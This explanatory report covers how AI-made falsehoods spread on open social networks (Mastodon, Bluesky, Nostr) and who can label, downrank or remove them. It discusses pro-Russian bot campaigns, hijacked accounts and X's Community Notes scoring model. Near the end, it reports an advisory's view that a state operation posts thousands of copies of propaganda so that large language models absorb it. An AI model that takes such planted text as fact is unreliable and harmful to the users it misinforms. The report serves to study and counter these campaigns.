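# Correcting AI-generated falsehoods on networks with no central moderator

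## What a network without a central moderator can and cannot do to a post

On X, Facebook or TikTok, one company owns the servers that hold the posts, the software that ranks them and the app in which most people read them. An open network runs on a public protocol, which is a set of rules for exchanging data that anyone may use. Many independent parties operate its servers and apps, and none of them controls every copy of a post. Mastodon, Bluesky and Nostr are all open networks, although they differ a good deal.

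An AI fabrication is a false claim, image, audio clip or video that its maker produced or altered with generative AI and presents as real. When somebody posts one on these networks, no central moderator can remove it for everybody. People can still attach a correction, meaning any message that accompanies or follows the falsehood and marks it as false or supplies missing context. Whether the correction reaches the people who see the fabrication depends on which servers hold the post and which software displays it.

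### What a central operator does about a falsehood

The company behind a centralized platform can label a false post by showing a warning or note beside it, downrank it so that fewer people see it, or remove it. It can also notify people who saw the post before it was known to be false. The company can carry out each of these editorial decisions only because it controls a particular part of the system. Labeling requires control of the app that displays the post. Downranking requires control of the software that assembles every feed, and removal requires control of the database from which every app loads its posts. Notification requires a log of who saw what.

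Friedl and Morgan (2024), in *Decentralised content moderation*, describe this as a matter of jurisdiction. On a large platform, only the company's own moderators can delete a post for all users. Others may share some of the work, as the volunteer moderators of Reddit's message boards do, but the company could take back their powers.

Suppose that at 7:40 on the morning of an election, an account posts an AI-generated photo of a polling station in flames and tells voters in that district to stay at home. The building is fine and voting continues. On a central platform, a moderator who learns of this at 8:15 can remove the photo, and from then on nobody's app can load it from the platform. The company can also notify every account whose feed displayed it. The company may not bother to act, and screenshots survive even if it does.

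### Mastodon and its instances

Mastodon is free software that anyone can use to run a social network. Each independently run server is called an instance, and instances exchange posts through ActivityPub, a World Wide Web Consortium standard. The wider network of ActivityPub servers is called the fediverse. In October 2026, FediDB's *Fediverse Software*, a running census, listed 8,699 Mastodon instances with 8.56 million accounts, of which 672,000 were active in a month. The fediverse as a whole had 13.9 million accounts, of which 1.3 million were active.

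A user joins one instance, whose administrator sets the local rules. According to *Navigating Decentralized Online Social Networks* (Jeong, Ng and colleagues, 2025), this home instance saves the user's posts in its own database and sends them to the other instances where the user has followers. Those instances may keep copies to show their own users, but the authoritative copy stays on the home instance. A post does not go to every server in the network, just as an email goes only to its recipients' servers.

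Suppose the polling-station photo comes from an account on instance A, with followers on B and C. The administrator of A can delete it for readers on A. The software also sends deletion requests to other instances, but they may not comply. The administrator of B can delete B's copy without waiting for A, or can block A entirely so that nobody on B sees anything more from A. Neither step changes what readers on C see. As Friedl and Morgan point out, no superior institution can ban an instance or impose a rule on all of them. If the forger runs instance A, which costs little, only the receiving instances can act against the photo.

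Downranking has little effect on a Mastodon home feed, which shows posts in chronological order. That leaves replies, such as one from a voter standing outside the school who writes under the photo that there is no fire. Kleppmann, Frazee and colleagues (2024), in *Bluesky and the AT Protocol*, describe a weakness in replies. A reply goes to the original poster's server, but not necessarily to every server that holds a copy of the post. A reader on server C may therefore see the burning building and none of the replies that dispute it, even though nobody has suppressed them.

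### Bluesky and the AT Protocol

Bluesky resembles the old Twitter closely enough that a reader could use it for years without noticing any decentralization. Kleppmann and colleagues, most of them on Bluesky's staff, wanted it that way. Their AT Protocol breaks a social network into separate services, each of which can have several competing operators. A post passes through them in roughly this order:

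1. The author's app writes the post into the author's repository, the store of everything that account has published. The repository sits on a personal data server. That server adds a digital signature, a cryptographic mark showing that the holder of a given key approved exactly this content.
2. A relay collects new records from the personal data servers it knows of, checks the signatures and merges the records into one public stream, the "firehose".
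3. Labelers, services that anyone may run, read the stream and publish labels. A label is a machine-readable tag on a post or account.
4. An App View indexes the stream. It assembles reply threads, counts likes and builds timelines, and it attaches the labels that a reader's app has asked for.
5. The client, the app or website through which a person reads the network, displays the result. Depending on the labels and the reader's settings, it may show a post with a badge, cover it with a warning or hide it.

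The signature verifies the post's authorship and wording but not its truth, so the photo of the burning polling station would still have a valid signature. Nobody who handles the post later can add a correction to it without invalidating the signature. A correction therefore has to be a separate object, in another user's repository or in a labeler's stream, and an App View or client has to display it with the post.

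Labels are the AT Protocol's main tool for moderating a post. A labeler can define its own labels, specifying whether each one covers the whole post, only the image or nothing, and whether the client should by default hide the post, warn about it or ignore the label. According to Bluesky's account of its moderation design, on a page of developer posts titled *Meet the second batch of AT Protocol Grant Recipients*, the Bluesky app has the company's own moderation built in. Users can also subscribe to other labelers. Those who object to the built-in moderation can switch to a client with different moderation.

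That built-in layer gives Bluesky something close to a central moderator. It applies by default to every user who signs up, whereas an independent labeler reaches only those who subscribe. Singh, Jarollahi and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Bluesky Content Moderation Service*, examined 10.6 million labels that the service put on posts in 2025. Bluesky reviewed 9.97 million user reports and removed 2.45 million items that year, according to its *2025 Transparency Report Overview*.

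For most readers, the company's moderators could cover the election photo with a warning or take it down. The audit suggests that this would be less routine than it sounds. The thirteen label types that Singh and colleagues analyzed cover sexual and graphic content, self-harm, hostility and spam, or are bare instructions to warn, hide or take down, and none of them marks a post as false. The median takedown label came 8.5 hours after the post, which for a photo posted at 7:40 a.m. would be 4:10 p.m.

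Even then, if the account is on an independent personal data server, the post's signed record stays there until that host deletes it, and the author can move the account to another host. Dropping the post from Bluesky's relay would have little effect. Pulsar's *ATProto relay observatory* compared relays over one hour on 12 October 2026 and found that Bluesky's main relay carried activity from about 215,700 users, while independent relays in Germany, Poland, Britain and India each carried activity from nearly the same number. Any App View that reads one of those relays can still index the photo, and a client that uses that App View can still show it.

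Some of the company's moderation applies only within one country. *Bluesky, censorship and country-based moderation* reports that in September 2024 the company introduced country-specific labels, which let it limit access to a post where a court or government had validly demanded this and leave the post visible elsewhere. Singh and colleagues found that these labelers apply automatically to people who connect from the country in question, with no setting to turn them off. The totals were small, with 68 labels for Germany, 31 for Turkey and 16 for Brazil. If an election authority obtained such a label for the photo, access would be limited for Bluesky's readers in that country, but voters abroad would still see it.

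Readers can also mute or block accounts. *Open or Blocked Skies?* (2026), which mapped blocking across 34 million Bluesky users, found that blocks outnumber official takedowns by several orders of magnitude. A block hides an account from the person who blocks it, or from everyone who subscribes to a shared blocklist, but nobody learns from it why a photo was false.

*Bluesky statistics*, from the independent tracker bskycheck, showed 48.0 million accounts on 2 December 2026, with 1.43 million active in a day. Bluesky (2026) reported 41.41 million accounts at the end of 2025. bskycheck's *Bluesky this week* (2026) recorded 2.74 million active accounts and 25 million posts over the week of 9 to 15 November. X is far bigger, with 600 million users according to Dina (2026) in *Bluesky launches group chats and pivots to communities as growth stalls*.

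### Nostr

Nostr has fewer parts. A user's software generates a secret key and a public key, and the public key is the user's identity. No server has to approve the account. *nips 0.0.36* on docs.rs reproduces the basic specification, which has only one type of object, the event. An ordinary post is an event that contains the text, the author's public key and a signature. The client sends it to one or more relays. A Nostr relay stores events and sends them to clients that ask, whereas the AT Protocol's relays merge everything into one stream. *The Nostr Protocol* on nostr.how explains that users generally choose their own relays, clients check the signatures, and relays don't need to communicate with one another.

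A Nostr relay operator can refuse or discard a post but cannot change it without invalidating its signature. The network's home page, *Notes and Other Stuff Transmitted by Relays*, gives the example of a post sent to three relays. One rejects it because the author is not a paying member, and the other two accept it. If a relay bans an author, the author announces a new list of relays, and followers' clients eventually start looking there.

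The election photo would fare much the same. If its author sends it to six relays and two of the operators delete it, readers who use the other four would still see it. The developer of a popular client could hide the photo from its users, but they could install another client. The design has no moderation service that is on by default for every new user, and no company with the standing to provide one.

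In its default feed, a Nostr client fetches posts only from accounts the reader follows. This keeps out spam, but it also keeps out corrections from strangers, such as someone who knows that the polling station is intact. A client can search for replies from anyone, but Kleppmann and colleagues note that two users can communicate only if they have at least one relay in common, and that nobody can predict who will see which message. They quote the creator of Nostr, who writes that "there are no guarantees of anything". User numbers are also uncertain, because nobody registers the keys, one person can make any number of them, and a count covers only the relays that the counter reads.

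### Encrypted messaging as a comparison

Moderators also cannot act on a false photo sent over WhatsApp or Signal, but for a different reason. Each service has an operator that runs the servers, issues the accounts and writes the app. The operator cannot read the messages it passes on, because they are end-to-end encrypted and only the devices in the conversation hold the keys.

If the photo turns up in a family group, the company cannot search for it or find the other groups that have it. It can still take measures that don't require reading messages. WhatsApp, for instance, marks messages that people have forwarded many times and limits how many chats can receive them at once. If a member of the group reports the photo, the company can close the sender's account, but copies remain on other people's phones.

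Posts on the three open networks are public, so a fact-checker can find the photo within minutes, count its copies and publish a label or a reply without asking permission. But the fact-checker has little control over what other users see. Proposals for open networks therefore tend to rely on outsiders who examine public posts, which would not work in a private encrypted chat.

### Who can do what, and for whom

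The table compares the three powers across network designs. It omits notification, the fourth thing a central operator can do, because no single party on an open network has a complete record of who saw a post.

| Design | Label | Downrank | Remove |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central platform | The company, for every reader | The company, for every reader | The company, for every reader |
| Mastodon | An instance's administrator, for that instance's users | Little to act on, since home feeds follow the order of time | The home administrator, for that instance and for any others that honor the deletion; any other administrator, for their own users |
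| Bluesky and the AT Protocol | Bluesky's moderators, for users of the Bluesky app; any other labeler, for its subscribers | Whoever runs a feed, for readers of that feed | The host of the personal data server, at the source, until the author moves; the operator of a relay or App View, for services and clients that depend on it |
| Nostr | Anyone, through a signed event, for readers whose clients fetch and display it | A client's developer, for users of that client | A relay operator, for people who read from that relay; a client's developer can hide the post from that client's users |
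| Encrypted messaging | The operator, from traces such as a forwarding count, without knowing the content | The operator, by limiting forwarding in general | The sender or a group administrator, for that chat, if the app allows it |

### Degrees of decentralization

The networks in the table differ in their degree of decentralization, which Friedl and Morgan insist is relative. They would compare the rows by how many parties have authority over a given post, whether anyone above those parties can overrule their decisions, and how easily a user can leave for another forum.

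According to Kleppmann and colleagues, a Mastodon user who moves to another instance gets a new username and loses other people's replies to old posts, as well as the list of followers if the old server no longer exists. Bluesky's designers set out to fix this with what they call "credible exit", meaning that others could offer an equivalent service with the same data if the company failed or lost its users' trust. *The Astrosky Ecosystem* (2026) describes a platform for astronomers that uses the same protocol and relies on this possibility. If Bluesky's operator turned hostile, users could move to new hosts and continue in a clone of the app.

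Few accounts have moved off Bluesky's servers so far. Sifa's *atproto stats for nerds* counted 69.5 million registered identities on those servers in September 2026. The figure exceeds the number of users because it includes bots and abandoned accounts. The nine independent hosts that Sifa lists by name had about 129,000 identities between them, or fewer than two for every thousand at Bluesky. The share was slightly higher among new accounts. In the November week covered by bskycheck, 4,357 of 138,076 new accounts (about 3%) were created on an independent host.

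Oshinowo, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Seeing the Politics of Decentralized Social Media Protocols*, interviewed ten developers and experts and concluded that power tends to concentrate again wherever running a component takes money or skill, as with the AT Protocol's relay. That example seems dated given the many relays in Pulsar's list. They also observed that in practice one client dominates the protocol, and that whoever controls it largely controls what people see. This observation has held up better. They found some clustering on Mastodon around the instance mastodon.social and on Nostr around the client Damus, but the administrator of mastodon.social and the makers of Damus can each decide only for their own instance or client.

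On Bluesky, one company's moderation decisions apply by default to nearly all readers, and few people opt out. On Mastodon, thousands of server operators each decide for a small part of the network. On Nostr, relay operators and client developers make their own decisions, and no default covers the whole network.

Lawmakers have tended to overlook these differences. Hof (2026), in *Fediverse Report*, objects that the EU KIDS Act, a European Commission proposal on online safety, treats every network as one entity that controls hosting, sign-up, clients and ranking, and that the fediverse cannot comply with such rules. An election authority would face the same problem with the burning polling station. For Bluesky, it could write to one company and expect this to affect most of the network's readers in its country. For Mastodon, it would have to work out which of 8,699 instances had received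 a copy, and for Nostr it would first have to find the relays.

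## How AI-made falsehoods spread on open networks

Counting the AI fabrications on a social network would require someone to check whether each post is false and whether a machine made it. Researchers who studied misinformation on Bluesky in 2024 instead collected the links in posts and looked up how reliable the linked websites were. They found very few links to unreliable websites, but this method misses AI fabrications that spread without a link. Later investigations have followed particular campaigns. Some of the most detailed data on how AI-made pictures spread come from X, which has a central operator.

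### Links to unreliable websites

Nogara, Samieyan Sahneh and colleagues (2025), in *A longitudinal analysis of misinformation, polarization and toxicity on Bluesky*, recorded Bluesky's firehose for 56 days, from 9 January to 4 March 2024. Bluesky stopped requiring invitations on 6 February, so the data cover about four weeks before and after the change. The team checked linked websites against ratings from NewsGuard, which scores news sites from 0 to 100 on matters such as transparency and the correction of errors, and classed sites with 30 points or fewer as low-credibility.

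Links to such sites appeared in 0.08% of posts, and ten accounts posted 62% of those links. On an average day, users linked to high-credibility sites 125 times as often.

Nogara and colleagues report that 0.08% of all posts linked to low-credibility sites. But they also put the daily share for high-credibility sites at about 10%, which is more than the 8.7% of posts that contained any link at all. The percentages make more sense as shares of the posts that had links. If so, fewer than one post in ten thousand linked to a low-credibility site, though the share is tiny on either reading.

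A moderator could deal with ten accounts in an afternoon, but Bluesky's moderators don't seem to have done so. When the team checked in November 2024, the company had deactivated or taken down 0.5% of the accounts in the data, and people who had shared low-credibility links were generally still on the network. This is consistent with Singh and colleagues' audit, which found no label for falsehood.

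*MurkySky* (Reddy and Ciampaglia, 2025) reports a similar count for 14 June to 29 August 2024. About 2% of the links that had a NewsGuard rating led to unreliable sites. The two studies measured different things, so this figure can't be compared directly with the earlier one, which is 25 times smaller. *MurkySky* set the cutoff for unreliable sites at 60 points instead of 30, and divided by the number of rated links instead of the number of posts. The first study's 125-to-1 ratio converts to a little under 1% of links, with a much stricter definition of an unreliable site, so the two studies agree fairly well.

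Both also predate the wave of new users who joined after the US presidential election of November 2024, and Reddy and Ciampaglia warn that their results may not hold for other periods. The audience leaned left and preferred established newspapers, which probably explains part of the result.

### What a link count leaves out

The photo of the burning polling station contains no link, so it would not have counted toward the 0.08% even if a million people had seen it on Bluesky in February 2024.

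NewsGuard's ratings covered only about one post in seventy in the data of Nogara and colleagues. More than nine posts in ten had no link, and NewsGuard had rated the linked site in only 16% of the rest. New websites are also unlikely to have a rating because NewsGuard's staff assess sites by hand, which Reddy and Ciampaglia acknowledge is slow and misses niche and emerging outlets. Somebody who uses a language model to fill a fake local newspaper with articles could publish for some time before NewsGuard rated the site.

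Each rating also applies to a whole website, not to individual articles. The two unreliable sites that Bluesky users linked to most in the summer of 2024 were Daily Kos and MSNBC, both of which publish plenty of true stories. Reddy and Ciampaglia therefore reason that their 2% figure is more likely too high than too low. That is fair for news articles, but it doesn't apply to images, videos and plain text.

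Running one detector over the images themselves instead could produce a count that falls from year to year while the true number rises. *The Synthetic Media Shift* (Chrysidis, Papadopoulos and Papadopoulos, 2026) tested specialized detectors and general vision-language models on images from X, and found that both became steadily worse at telling AI-made pictures from authentic ones as the generators improved.

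Bluesky is convenient to study because anyone can read its firehose. Mastodon has no equivalent. Reddy and Ciampaglia point out that its data are scattered across instances and that some administrators discourage researchers from collecting them. On Nostr, any count of posts, like any count of users, depends on which relays the researcher reads. The Bluesky percentages can't be used to estimate those for Nostr or for Farcaster, another open network, which registers its accounts on a blockchain.

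### The Roska Bridge campaign

In July 2026 the Finnish company CheckFirst, which investigates information manipulation, published *Roska Bridge* (Zoé D., 2026). It describes hundreds of accounts that posted pro-Russian propaganda on Mastodon and Bluesky between September 2025 and May 2026. Much of their material matched that of the Pravda network, a group of pro-Kremlin news sites with editions for more than 90 countries. The accounts copied text and pictures from Pravda's articles but never linked to them, so a count of links would largely have missed this activity.

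The campaign takes its name from Brid.gy, an open-source tool that automatically copies posts from one network to another. The operators would open an account on a Mastodon instance, typically one with loose sign-up rules and little supervision. For about ten days, the account published pro-Russian posts and reposted similar ones. The operators then connected it to Brid.gy, and its posts also appeared on Bluesky under a username ending in "ap.brid.gy".

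Some administrators approve every new member by hand, but this didn't always help. One of them told Zoé D. that the operators kept applying until a convincing account got through, then used Mastodon's invitation feature to bring in the rest.

The timing of the posts suggests automation. On 23 April 2026 the Serbian edition of Pravda published an item at 7:38 a.m., and the same words and picture appeared on Bluesky at 7:45, with the text cut off mid-sentence. An item from the French edition reached Bluesky in two minutes. Some accounts posted up to 200 times in 24 hours. Within about 40 hours in early May, at least twelve accounts posted an identical sentence about a deadly 2014 fire in Odessa.

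Zoé D. found signs of AI mainly in the profiles, some of which had AI-generated pictures and descriptions that read like template output. One profile introduced its owner as an "Archaeologist who cares about the welfare of amphibians and keeps up with Cooking". Its photo appears to show a real psychotherapist in Colorado. The posts mostly recycled older propaganda. One used a photo of an allegedly wounded Ukrainian soldier with a Nazi tattoo. The photo had circulated on pro-Russian Telegram channels since at least June 2023, and fact-checkers at Open.online had already debunked it. Few of the posts were AI fabrications in the strict sense, but the same accounts could distribute fabrications just as easily.

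The case better shows what happens when nobody can remove an account everywhere. Accounts that vanished from Bluesky, presumably because its moderators removed them, kept posting from their Mastodon instances. Zoé D. wrote to ten administrators of those instances and received two replies. Brid.gy's team answered within three hours. Its two members work on the tool part time and say they have "no deep expertise in misinformation". They block what they can and rely on others to find the rest.

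The evidence suggests that the posts had little audience, although Zoé D. writes of "widespread dissemination". The profiles showed no likes, reposts or comments from Bluesky users outside the network, and two accounts that had posted heavily for a fortnight had no followers. Some users may have found the posts by searching for popular hashtags such as #Hormuz, which the operators added for that purpose, but such views leave no public trace.

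However, the search method made it more likely that the accounts found would have few followers. CheckFirst's software looked for bridged accounts with fewer than ten followers and no banner image, so it would have missed any account that had built an audience. Zoé D. also could not establish how far the network extended on Mastodon, and says there is no formal proof of a link to the people behind Pravda, although the matching texts and times make one likely.

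IFTAS's *Coordinated Pro-Russian Propaganda Network Targeting ActivityPub and ATProto Services* supports the main findings. IFTAS, a nonprofit that helps the volunteer moderators of open networks, had been tracking such accounts on Mastodon since 15 September 2025. It tells administrators to look for new accounts whose first or only follow is the bridge to Bluesky.

Bluesky removed 3,619 accounts for suspected influence operations in 2025, according to its transparency report for that year. The figure depends on how hard its staff looked as well as on how many such accounts existed, and it does not measure how many people read the accounts' posts.

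### Stolen accounts and unwatched servers

An operator who lacks followers can hijack accounts that already have them. The Star's *Bluesky says Kremlin is hacking its platform to spread propaganda* (2026) describes an academic named Gilbert, who posts rarely and usually about natural resources. In April 2026, a video styled as a news report appeared on his account without his knowledge, blaming a shortage of police officers in France on the country's support for Ukraine. Bluesky and researchers at Clemson University, who work with a group of volunteer monitors called the dTeam, say that hijackers posted fake news reports from hundreds of stolen accounts.

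Hijacking an account avoids most of the signs that gave Roska Bridge away. A hijacked account has a history, a plausible description and followers who know the owner, some of whom are influential in their fields. Its posts also carry a valid signature. The Star does not report how many people saw the videos, so it is unclear how much the owners' reputations helped them spread.

The operators have also begun to bypass the bridge. In November 2026, Portal Kombat, the Russian state-sponsored operation that includes the Pravda network, moved its account creation from Mastodon's protocol to the AT Protocol, according to IFTAS's advisory *Portal Kombat Activity Shifting to AT Protocol PDS Operations* (5 December 2026). It now registers accounts directly on independent personal data servers that are open to anyone and may be unmonitored.

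The bots sign up slowly, so an administrator would see only a handful of new accounts a day, too few to trigger the limits that many servers place on mass sign-ups. IFTAS advises administrators to require invitation codes, add a test that is hard for bots, and check more closely anyone who registers with a throwaway email address.

The move makes the accounts harder for researchers to identify. CheckFirst could pick out the bridged accounts partly because every username ended in "ap.brid.gy", which is missing from the usernames of accounts created on the AT Protocol.

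### AI-made images and video on X

None of these cases shows whether an AI-made picture spreads better than an ordinary fake. Chrysidis and colleagues tried to answer this using X's Community Notes. A community note is a short correction that one user writes and that X displays under a post once enough other users rate it helpful. The team took all notes from January 2021 to January 2026 that marked a post as misleading, kept those that mentioned an image or video, and retrieved the posts, which left just over 152,000 note-post pairs.

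The researchers sorted the posts into three categories using keywords in the notes and a vision-language model. Miscaptioned posts present real images or footage in a misleading context, edited posts contain digitally altered material, and AI-generated posts contain synthetic material. When they checked a sample of 600 posts by hand, they agreed with the automatic label for 91% of the AI-generated images and 87% of the AI-generated videos.

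Miscaptioned material made up the largest share, as the table shows. The AI-generated share has been growing, though, and its jumps often came when a new generator was released or an existing one became free to use.

| Category | Share of image posts | Share of video posts | Virality share, images | Virality share, videos |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Miscaptioned | 60.2% | 75.6% | 0.91 | 0.97 |
| Edited | 23.3% | 9.3% | 1.02 | 1.13 |
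| AI-generated | 16.3% | 12.8% | 1.56 | 1.25 |

To measure attention, Chrysidis and colleagues added up each post's reposts, likes and replies. They called a post viral if its total was in the top 1% for that month among posts of the same medium. The virality share V of a category c in a month m is then

V(c, m) = P(c | viral, m) / P(c | m)

The ratio is a category's share of viral posts divided by its share of all posts in the data. A value of 1 means the category is as common among viral posts as it is among all posts. The ratio averaged 1.56 for AI-generated images and 1.25 for AI-generated videos. So if AI-generated images made up 16 of every 100 image posts in a month, a ratio of 1.56 would mean they made up about 25 of every 100 viral image posts.

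The difference is real, but the comparison is only with other misleading posts, so it doesn't show that AI fabrications travel further than true reports. The top 1% of a month's posts is a small group, and the values vary a lot from month to month. The measure also doesn't account for how many followers the author had. Most importantly, the data could include only posts that a user had noticed and written a note about, and that were still online when the researchers collected them, so any fake that fooled everybody would be missing.

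Another reason for caution in applying the result to open networks is that likes can matter less there than on X. AI-generated posts on X drew relatively many likes but relatively few reposts and replies, whereas miscaptioned ones tended to start arguments. X uses likes to help decide which posts to show each user. On Mastodon, a like doesn't put a post into anyone's home feed, and a picture reaches new people mainly through reposts. AI-made images should therefore have less of an advantage on Mastodon, and probably on Nostr clients that show only posts from accounts the reader follows. Bluesky falls somewhere in between, because its users can choose feeds that rank posts by popularity. These are inferences from the networks' designs and would need to be checked against data from those networks.

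### How large the harm is

There is a good argument that people worry too much about AI fabrications. Falsehoods were already plentiful, and their effect depends on how many people see them and are inclined to believe them, which doesn't change when fakes become easier to make. Somebody who wants to portray Ukrainian soldiers as Nazis can reuse a photo from 2023, as the Roska Bridge accounts did. In the notes data from X, authentic images with misleading captions still outnumbered AI-generated ones by nearly four to one, and the ratio for videos was about six to one. Bluesky's users, at least in 2024, linked overwhelmingly to established news outlets. The accounts that posted up to 200 times a day to no audience illustrate how little volume achieves by itself.

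Full Fact's *AI-Generated Misinformation in the UK* can be used to test this argument because it tries to separate harmful cases from harmless ones. Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, worked with the University of Westminster on the study. It covers 112 pieces of AI-made or AI-altered false information from 1 January 2025 to 31 March 2026, including videos, audio clips, images and false statements by chatbots. People in the UK had seen them tens of millions of times in total.

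The researchers judged each item with a model for predicting the consequences of false claims. Cunliffe-Jones, the founder of the fact-checking organization Africa Check, developed the model in a four-year project, drawing on a close examination of 250 examples of false information. CAMRI's *Trial finds predictive model helps fact-checkers identify false claims* reports that three fact-checking organizations in Europe and Africa tried tools based on the model in 2024.

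Of the 112 items, 94 gave people a substantively false or misleading understanding of something, while the other 18 were wrong only in some narrow respect. The researchers judged that 46 items (41%) had a substantive potential to cause or contribute to specific harm, such as financial loss through a scam, damage to health or serious social unrest. They saw little or no such potential in the other 66 (59%).

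These are judgments about potential harm. A fake doctor who recommends a useless remedy is counted among the 46 because somebody might follow the advice, whether or not anyone did. The sample is also not random. Full Fact calls it a snapshot, and fact-checkers have good reason to pick claims that look consequential, so the harmful share of all AI fabrications is presumably lower than 41%. Full Fact's *What's the harm?* (2026) also reports that AI-generated false content now makes up nearly a quarter of everything the charity checks. That figure is affected by the same selection, and it describes a fact-checker's workload rather than what an ordinary person sees in a day.

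The sceptics are probably right that most AI fabrications have very little effect, even among those that attract a fact-checker's attention. But their argument relies on averages, and the harm is unlikely to be spread evenly. Full Fact classified the possible outcomes by who might suffer from them. It found that 39 could have affected a large part of society or all of it, ten could have affected a particular community, such as Muslims, Jews or trans people, eight could have hit individuals at random, as scams do, and one could have affected a specific person.

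The faked polling station fire would belong with the serious cases. It could do harm without reaching a large audience or being believed for long. If a few thousand voters in one district believe it until the polls close, the damage may already be done, and no survey of a network's links or average virality would detect it.

Small audiences on open networks limit the damage for now. Bluesky's daily users are few and spread over many countries, so a fabrication would usually have to reach a larger platform before it could affect a national election. A small audience offers less protection when the operators don't need human readers. IFTAS believes that Portal Kombat wants to publish thousands of copies of the same post so that large language models absorb its version of events. An account without followers works as well as any other for this, as long as the companies collecting text for their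 models pick up its posts. The advisory does not report whether they have, or whether any model's answers have changed as a result.

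## The case for notes written and rated by users

Community Notes, X's system of corrections that users write and rate, began in January 2021 as a pilot named Birdwatch. In *Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes*, Goyal, Arora and Goel (2026) list YouTube, TikTok and Meta among the companies that have since launched something similar. Its supporters also see it as a model for open networks, because server owners don't have to judge whether a post is true.

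### The argument for letting users decide

*The Making of Community Notes*, by Baxter, Coleman and colleagues, describes how they came to build the system at Twitter. In late 2019, social media companies relied on their own staff or professional media organizations to assess doubtful posts. There were too few of these checkers, and they often needed several days to check a claim. Many users also did not want a technology or media company to decide what was misleading. A company can hire more checkers, but this won't win over users who distrust it.

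The team therefore wanted notes that would inform people on both sides of a political argument. Each note addresses one post and cites a source. Its author is anonymous so that readers judge the note by its content.

Choosing which notes to display was harder. Early in the pilot, a note qualified if 84% of raters found it helpful. This rule favors whichever camp has the most raters. The team tried several alternatives on pilot data and chose bridging, which rewards agreement between people who usually disagree.

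X publishes the scoring code, the notes and the ratings, with pseudonyms in place of usernames. Anyone can rerun the calculation and check whether the company has favored a note. Competitors can also study the code. Meta's description of its own program, in the Oversight Board's *Community Notes PAO Request* (2025), links to X's public repository.

X runs the only scorer whose results appear on X, and its staff choose the settings. An open network could put the ratings on a public protocol, so that several groups could score them independently. A reader who distrusted one group could then switch to a client that uses another group's scores.

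### How the scoring model works

Raters mark a note as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful, which the software records as 1, 0.5 or 0. It then fits a model, known as a matrix factorization, that tries to predict every rating from a few numbers:

predicted rating = μ + i_u + i_n + f_u · f_n

- μ is a baseline for all ratings of all notes.
- i_u is the rater's intercept. It is high for people who call most notes helpful and low for people who are hard to please.
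- f_u is the rater's viewpoint, a position on a single axis, and f_n is the note's position on the same axis. Their product raises the predicted rating when the two have the same sign and lowers it when the signs differ.
- i_n is the note's intercept, the part of its ratings that the other terms leave unexplained. X uses this number to decide whether to show the note.

The software infers viewpoints from the ratings by placing people who tend to rate alike near one another, without any labels for who is on the left or the right. Goyal and colleagues point out that the direction of the axis is arbitrary, because multiplying every f_u and f_n by −1 leaves all the predictions unchanged. On X, the axis follows politics closely, with left-leaning raters on the negative side, according to *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (Li and Bakker, 2026).

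The software searches for the values that minimize the squared prediction errors plus a penalty on large values. X's designers penalized intercepts five times as heavily as viewpoints. The model therefore attributes a rating to the note's own merit only when shared viewpoint can't account for it.

Suppose two people write notes under the AI-generated photo of the burning polling station. One accuses a rival party of trying to steal the election. The other writes that the school is undamaged and open for voting, and links to the election office. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume that μ = 0.4, i_u = 0, and every rater has a viewpoint of +1 or −1.

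Raters at +1 love the accusing note and give it 1, while raters at −1 give it 0. The model has to satisfy two equations:

1 = 0.4 + i_n + f_n

0 = 0.4 + i_n − f_n

Adding the two equations gives 1 = 0.8 + 2i_n, so i_n = 0.1 and f_n = 0.5. The factual note averages 0.9 from each side. Its average rating doesn't differ by viewpoint, so f_n = 0 and i_n = 0.5. With a threshold of 0.40 for i_n, X would show only the factual note.

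The result does not depend on which side has more raters. If nine raters in ten were at +1, 90% of all raters would call the accusing note helpful, enough to pass the pilot's 84% rule. The note's intercept would still be 0.1, because the two equations would be the same.

The penalty matters when only one side has rated a note. If the accusing note has a rating of 1 from the +1 side and none from the other, any i_n and f_n that add up to 0.6 fit the rating. The penalty weights the intercept more heavily and is proportional to 5i_n² + f_n². That expression equals 1.8 if the whole 0.6 is assigned to the intercept and 0.36 if it is all assigned to viewpoint. Its minimum is 0.30, again at i_n = 0.1 and f_n = 0.5. The factual note would also stay hidden if only one side had rated it.

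| Note | Ratings | i_n | f_n | Shown at 0.40? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accusing | 1 from one side, 0 from the other | 0.1 | 0.5 | No |
| Accusing | 1 from one side only | 0.1 | 0.5 | No |
| Factual | 0.9 from both sides | 0.5 | 0 | Yes |
| Factual | 0.9 from one side only | 0.08 | 0.42 | No |

These figures assume that the model fits the ratings exactly. In practice the penalty also pulls i_n toward zero, more strongly when a note has few ratings. Goyal and colleagues give the estimate, with the other terms held fixed, as the sum of the parts of the ratings that those terms leave unexplained, divided by n + λ, where n is the number of ratings and λ is the weight of the penalty. For the factual note, the unexplained part of each rating is 0.5. If λ were 5, a value chosen only for illustration, ten ratings would give an intercept of 0.33 and thirty would give 0.43. A good note can therefore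 miss the threshold just because too few people have rated it.

The published code sets the default threshold for showing a note at 0.40 and raises it to 0.50 for notes whose critics keep giving the same reason. The main threshold for the status "not helpful" is −0.05 for a note with f_n = 0, and it falls as the note becomes more divisive. At f_n = 0.5 it is −0.45, so opposition from one camp will rarely be enough to give a note that status.

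X has added many other rules. According to Community Notes' documentation on contributor scores, X requires ten ratings from a new rater before any of them can count, and it excludes contributors whose own scores are too low. Community Notes' *Update ranking-notes.md* (2025) describes several versions of the model, which X runs on different subsets of the ratings, such as those from countries where the program is well established or those on a single topic. Anyone copying the system would have to copy or replace these rules as well as the formula.

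### How accurate the notes are

The intercept measures agreement between people who usually disagree, but they could agree on something false. Goyal and colleagues acknowledge that there is no ground truth for a note's quality, and that any attempt to supply one would draw criticism from one or both political camps. Baxter and colleagues argue that, in a polarized population, raters from opposing camps tend to agree that a note is helpful only when it is also very accurate. Researchers can test this claim by checking the accuracy of notes that both camps rate as helpful.

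In the best-known test of user-written notes, published in the medical journal JAMA in 2024, Matthew Allen and colleagues found that 97% of the notes they examined about COVID-19 and vaccines were entirely accurate. That is impressive for volunteers, although people writing notes about vaccines can cite extensive material from medical authorities. Someone trying to show that a new photo is fake may have no such source.

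*From Birdwatch to Community Notes, from Twitter to X* (Mohammadi, Chinichian and colleagues, 2025) reviews four years of research on the system and reports substantial agreement between contributors and professional fact-checkers in their assessments of posts. But some of the contributors' accuracy comes from the professionals' work. One note in twenty explicitly cites a fact-checking source, and the share is higher on sensitive topics. A network that copied the notes system would still need somebody to do the original reporting.

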